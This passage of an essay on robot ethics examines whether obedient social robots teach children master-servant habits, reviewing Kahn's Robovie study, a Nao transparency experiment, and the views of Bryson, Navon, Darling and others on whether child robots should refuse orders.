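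The interviews suggest that some children mistreat robots even when they see them as more than objects. A child who hits a robot while believing it can perceive the blow may be practicing cruelty. But the child may also be finding out how the robot works, and children have long broken toys and played games that reverse who is in charge. Adults may affect what the child learns. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) examines how parents respond when children are aggressive toward home robots and smart speakers. A parent who steps in could use the outburst to teach the child how to treat people.

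### Rudeness to a device is not yet a view of people

The studies of insults and abuse record how children treat machines, but Kahn's prediction is about how they will treat people. In its strongest form, it is that children will come to believe it is normal for one party to command and another to serve. A child could shout at Alexa every day without forming this belief, or form it while speaking politely, since a master can say "please" to a servant. Smart speakers that reward good manners might therefore improve how children talk without affecting the belief that worried Kahn.

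Such a change would probably take years to appear, and there seems to be no long-term study of it. In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) followed nine families for five weeks after they received their first voice assistant, but the researchers studied communication failures with the device. In *Alexa, shut up!*, Strathmann, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) studied negative ways of speaking to voice assistants in family homes over two and a half years. Even a study that long can't settle the question unless it also examines how children treat one another.

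To test carryover properly, researchers would have to give some children a robot that always obeys and others one that sometimes refuses, then observe over several years how each group settles disputes with siblings and classmates. They could also borrow the interview method from the Robovie study and ask the children whether it is all right for one child always to decide what the others play, and whether it would still be all right in a country where everybody did it. The researchers would also need to record how the children spent their time to distinguish carryover from displacement, that is, to tell whether children with the obedient robot had learned to dominate or had merely had less practice at giving way.

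## Should robots refuse orders? Kahn's dilemma and the replies of robot ethicists

Nobody has run the long-term experiment needed to settle whether obedient robots harm children, but designers already have to decide how a child's robot responds to orders. At the end of the 2012 paper, Kahn and colleagues described two ways to design a personified robot and found both problematic.

A designer can build a robot that lets people treat it as an object. This is safe only if neither carryover nor displacement does serious harm, which Kahn and colleagues were unwilling to assume. The designer can instead build a robot that protests, as Robovie did when it was told to go into the closet. But Robovie's protests implied that it had feelings and that people could wrong it. Kahn and colleagues, citing the philosopher John Searle, say that robots lack these qualities and arguably can never have them.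 So the robot that might be better for a child's moral development would also mislead the child about what it is.

Kahn and colleagues had "no easy answer" to the worry that social robots could foster master–servant relationships. Their one suggestion was that people keep speaking up for the richest forms of human experience, such as creativity, moral accountability, love, and sleeping under the night sky. They also mentioned the philosopher Martin Buber's I–Thou relation, in which a person meets another as a full partner rather than dealing with an object (I–It). They hoped that such experiences could become benchmarks for holding robot makers accountable.

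Buber's philosophy fits their worry because he thought that relationships shape the people in them. As Navon (2021) notes in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Buber held that there is no "I" on its own, only the I of I–Thou and the I of I–It. On this view, spending afternoons giving orders to a robot shapes the kind of person a child becomes, regardless of what the robot is.

However, a designer can't work out from the suggestion what the robot should do when a boy orders it to play his game. The nine benchmarks that Kahn and colleagues proposed in 2007 don't help either, because an obedient robot falls short on the benchmark of reciprocity and one that feigns hurt feelings falls short on authenticity of relation.

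### Refusing without claiming to be hurt

I think the dilemma is less strict than it looks, because a machine can refuse an order without claiming to feel anything. A chess program rejects illegal moves, and nobody thinks it is upset by them. Robovie complained about the rules of a game, saying it deserved more guesses, but it also said it was hurt and scared. A designer could keep the complaint about the game and remove the claims about feelings.

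The children seem to have found the complaint about the game persuasive. Kahn and colleagues report that 73% said it was not all right to stop Robovie before it had finished its turn, more than objected to putting it in the closet. They also report that 88% agreed that stopping the game was unfair to Robovie. But the children had heard all of Robovie's protests by then, and some may have cared about its turn only because they thought it was upset. To test this, researchers would have to let one group hear only the complaint about turns.

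Suppose the eight-year-old's robot said, "You picked the last game, so it's my pick. Do you want a different rule?" It would make no false claim about its feelings, and the boy would have to accept a limit on what he can demand or think of a fairer rule. If he couldn't change the rules and the robot only enforced ones his parents had set, he would be in what Piaget called a heteronomous relationship, with the robot acting for his parents. Because the robot has no wishes, the boy would be learning to respect an agreement rather than another party's wishes, which is less than Kahn wanted but more than an obedient robot offers.

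A robot's refusal may also do less to weaken the master–servant relationship when the owner has paid for a robot that refuses. In 2007, Kahn and colleagues imagined a home robot that reads its owner's email and says that calling Mom should be the evening's priority. The owner objects that giving instructions isn't the robot's role, and the robot replies that it is autonomous and "that's what you bought". An adult who tires of this can presumably return the robot, and so remains its master. A child doesn't have that control as long as only the parents can change the settings.

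A robot's pushback can also go too far. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) draw on Kahn's AIBO studies in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, but they worry about robots that have power over children. They find it hard to object to a robot that stops a child from running into traffic, but they see a slippery slope toward "authoritarian robotics" and imagine a robot that confiscates a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity. Designers could avoid most of this danger by letting the robot decline an activity, such as another hand of cards, but not restrain the child.

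### Bryson: servants that nobody mistakes for friends

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants robots to obey and thinks the mistake is making them seem like people. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that it is right for robots to serve because people build them, own them and choose their goals. By "slaves" Bryson means "servants you own", not people you own. Bryson says that designers should avoid giving robots a human form, that owners should be able to see the program behind the social interface, and that builders should make sure nobody owes a robot anything. Bryson later explained in a blog post, *clones should not be slaves* (2015), that we will own whatever we manufacture, so we shouldn't manufacture anything that people could wrong.

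The 2010 chapter does not cite Kahn, but Bryson has a similar concern that robots could displace human relationships, because people have limited time for social relationships and find robots' predictability tempting. Someone who is tired of a robot can turn it off without asking its opinion. Bryson suspects that people who want robots as peers may really want a peer "that will never argue", which describes the eight-year-old's robot friend well. But Bryson calls this narcissism "probably mostly harmless" and objects mainly to the waste of time and attention that could go to people. The argument gives little space to Kahn's fear that people who get used to commanding robots would treat other people the same way.

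Bryson's proposal would undercut premise 1 of Kahn's argument, since a child who orders around a machine that doesn't seem like a companion is not dominating a friend. Bryson expects home robots' first jobs to include minding and tutoring children, and says neither job requires a humanlike robot.

Making robots less humanlike would not always stop people from befriending them. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, cite evidence that owners become emotionally attached to cleaning robots, and the Scottish girl who called Alexa a friend was talking to a loudspeaker. Navon also reports an objection from Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who point out that a companion for a child or a patient has to win trust, so removing its humanlike features would defeat its purpose. Bryson could answer that we should not build companions at all, but that would require companies to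 give up a product that many people seem to want.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

Bryson also hopes that accurate public information will keep people from getting too involved with robots. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, tested a version of this idea with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced, while an experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times.

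She told half of the children what Nao lacked, for example that it had no favorite color, felt nothing, and didn't care if it lost a game. At one point she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on as before. The other half heard remarks of about the same length on unrelated topics, such as fairy tales. Nao said the same things to everyone. Afterwards, the children answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

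| Average rating | Told what Nao lacks | Told unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao can think, choose and have emotions | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| I trust Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations greatly changed what the children believed about Nao and slightly reduced their trust in it, but had no statistically significant effect on closeness, which van Straten and colleagues measured with statements such as "Nao is a friend". The children could apparently accept that a robot feels nothing and still regard it as a friend, so this kind of openness does not remove premise 1.

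It might still weaken carryover, because a child who believes that a robot wants nothing isn't overriding anyone's wishes by giving it orders, and may be less likely to learn to override other people's. However, the experimenter also told these children that robots "do what people want them to do", and they felt about as close to the robot as the other children did. This combination of closeness and obedience is what troubled Kahn.

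The researchers did not examine whether the children ordered Nao around or how they treated one another later, and one short session can't show how children would feel after a year with a robot at home. But the study suggests a more honest way for robots to push back. Parents could buy a robot that insists on taking turns and still explain to their children that it has no feelings.

### Navon: a servant with a courteous master

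Mois Navon, a scholar of Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University, starts from a problem very close to Kahn's, although he doesn't cite Kahn. He takes the problem from Cappuccio and colleagues, who observed in 2019 that engineers design social robots to be like humans but also to belong to humans and obey them. The more capable these robots become, the more they will seem like slaves.

Navon accepts robots' servitude but wants owners to treat them well, for the sake of the owners' own character. His model is Moses Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, who permitted slavery in his legal code but called on owners to share their food with their slaves, speak to them calmly and listen to their complaints. Applied to robots, this means saying "please" and "thank you", and never screaming at the robot or hitting it. Navon borrows only this standard of conduct, and stresses that nothing can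 justify owning human beings today.

He also thinks that calling the robot a servant guards against illusion. If we believed the relationship was genuine, we would have to think of ourselves as slaveholders, and our disgust at that idea reminds us that the robot is a machine. This might work for adults who know the history of slavery, but seems less likely to work for children. In the Robovie interviews, one child called the robot "your personal slave" to explain why it was all right to own it.

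Navon considers evidence of how mastery affects the master. He quotes Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist who escaped from slavery, on a kind and pious woman who became fierce after she began to hold slaves. "Slavery proved as injurious to her as it did to me," Douglass wrote. Navon argues that the harm came from her belief that she had to treat Douglass as less than human and subdue him, whereas an obedient machine would never give its owner a reason to impose her will.

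This is a reasonable answer to the fear that owning robots will make people cruel, but it doesn't address Kahn's worry, because a child who never has to impose his will on a companion also never has to compromise with it. Navon quotes an objection much closer to Kahn's from L. F. Miller, who wrote in 2017 that one should not treat the world "as a place in which your will is absolute". Navon again replies that the owner should behave well, but a child who gives orders politely still gets everything he asks for.

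Because Maimonides told masters to listen to complaints, Navon wants engineers to program robots to object calmly and refuse to comply when their owners abuse them. A servant who does this, he argues, is no longer a slave. The robot need not claim to be hurt, which avoids the deception that bothered Kahn and colleagues. But it would object to screaming, which the eight-year-old doesn't do. For Navon's proposal to address the master–servant worry, the robot would sometimes have to refuse polite requests too.

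### Darling and Jecker: protecting the robot

*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), by Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, explores whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protections for robotic companions, similar to laws against animal abuse. These protections would not require robots to feel pain. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, Darling argues that we protect animals partly because we bond with them, and people bond with robots too. In one demonstration, participants were very reluctant to destroy a toy robot. After much agonizing, one man struck it with a hatchet, and the room fell silent.

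Darling is also concerned with the character of the person who hits a robot. Zuckerman (2013), in *kate darling on robot ethics*, recounts Darling's story of a woman who said she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked if that made her a bad person. Darling said yes. A possible objection is that few people would want a law to protect stuffed animals. On this point, Zuckerman reports that Darling cited evidence from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots.

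The proposal is weakest on evidence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Kate Darling*, Darling was asked whether abusing robots desensitizes people and said that "we don't know". That uncertainty might be reason enough for a parent to forbid a child to kick the family robot, but it is weak support for a law. Such a law would also leave the master–servant relationship in place, just as laws against animal abuse ban beating a dog but not giving it orders.

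Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, goes further and argues that people can wrong robots. In the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, she questions the assumption that robots are simply machines to serve us. Manufacturers design social robots so that people will bond with them, she says, so people should be equally thoughtful about how they treat them. If robots can be victims, Robovie's protests were less misleading than Kahn and colleagues thought, and designers would have less reason to feel guilty about building in pushback. But people also bond with cars and wedding rings, so bonding with a robot doesn't show that it has interests anyone could harm.

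### Is reciprocity with a robot worth having?

One-sided relationships remain a concern in recent discussion of social robots. The World Economic Forum's *Human-robot interaction is coming. Are we ready for it?* (2025) lists non-reciprocity and new kinds of deception among the ways dealing with a social robot differs from dealing with a person. It covers social robots in general, so it offers little help to a company deciding how obedient a child's toy should be.

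The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe objects to making robots reciprocate as a way to avoid master–servant relationships. She cites the reciprocity benchmark that Kahn and colleagues proposed and asks what would happen if engineers met it. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, summarize her argument that a robot can't truly reciprocate and that its appearance of reciprocity serves only to gain acceptance, so the relationship rests on deception. Van Wynsberghe would rather engineers build robots that help people care for one another.

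The charge of deception is strongest against a robot like Robovie, which said it was scared, and weaker against one that keeps to agreed turns and whose owners say openly that it feels nothing. Van Wynsberghe's other doubt, whether skills practiced with a subservient machine would transfer to unpredictable human beings, is harder to answer. It also applies to robots that push back. Kahn's fear about bad habits and the hope that a refusing robot could teach compromise both assume that habits carry over from robots to people. If they don't, bossing a robot does no harm that way, but a robot that refuses does no good either, and children would still need to practice compromise with other children.

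Prescott and Robillard doubt that a relationship has to be equal to be good. They point out that people value pets for their loyalty and unconditional affection, even though the relationship is unequal, and suggest that people could value robots similarly. They also think the ethical risk rises as a relationship with a robot becomes more intense or emotional, or as the balance of power becomes more equal or favors the robot. By that standard, a child's control over a robot makes the relationship safer.

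This is almost the opposite of Kahn's view, but the two concern different dangers. A robot with power over a child could manipulate or restrain the child, and obedience reduces that risk. Kahn was worried about the other people in the child's life, and an obedient robot does nothing to protect them. A robot that can decline to play but can't make the child do anything would partly address both concerns.
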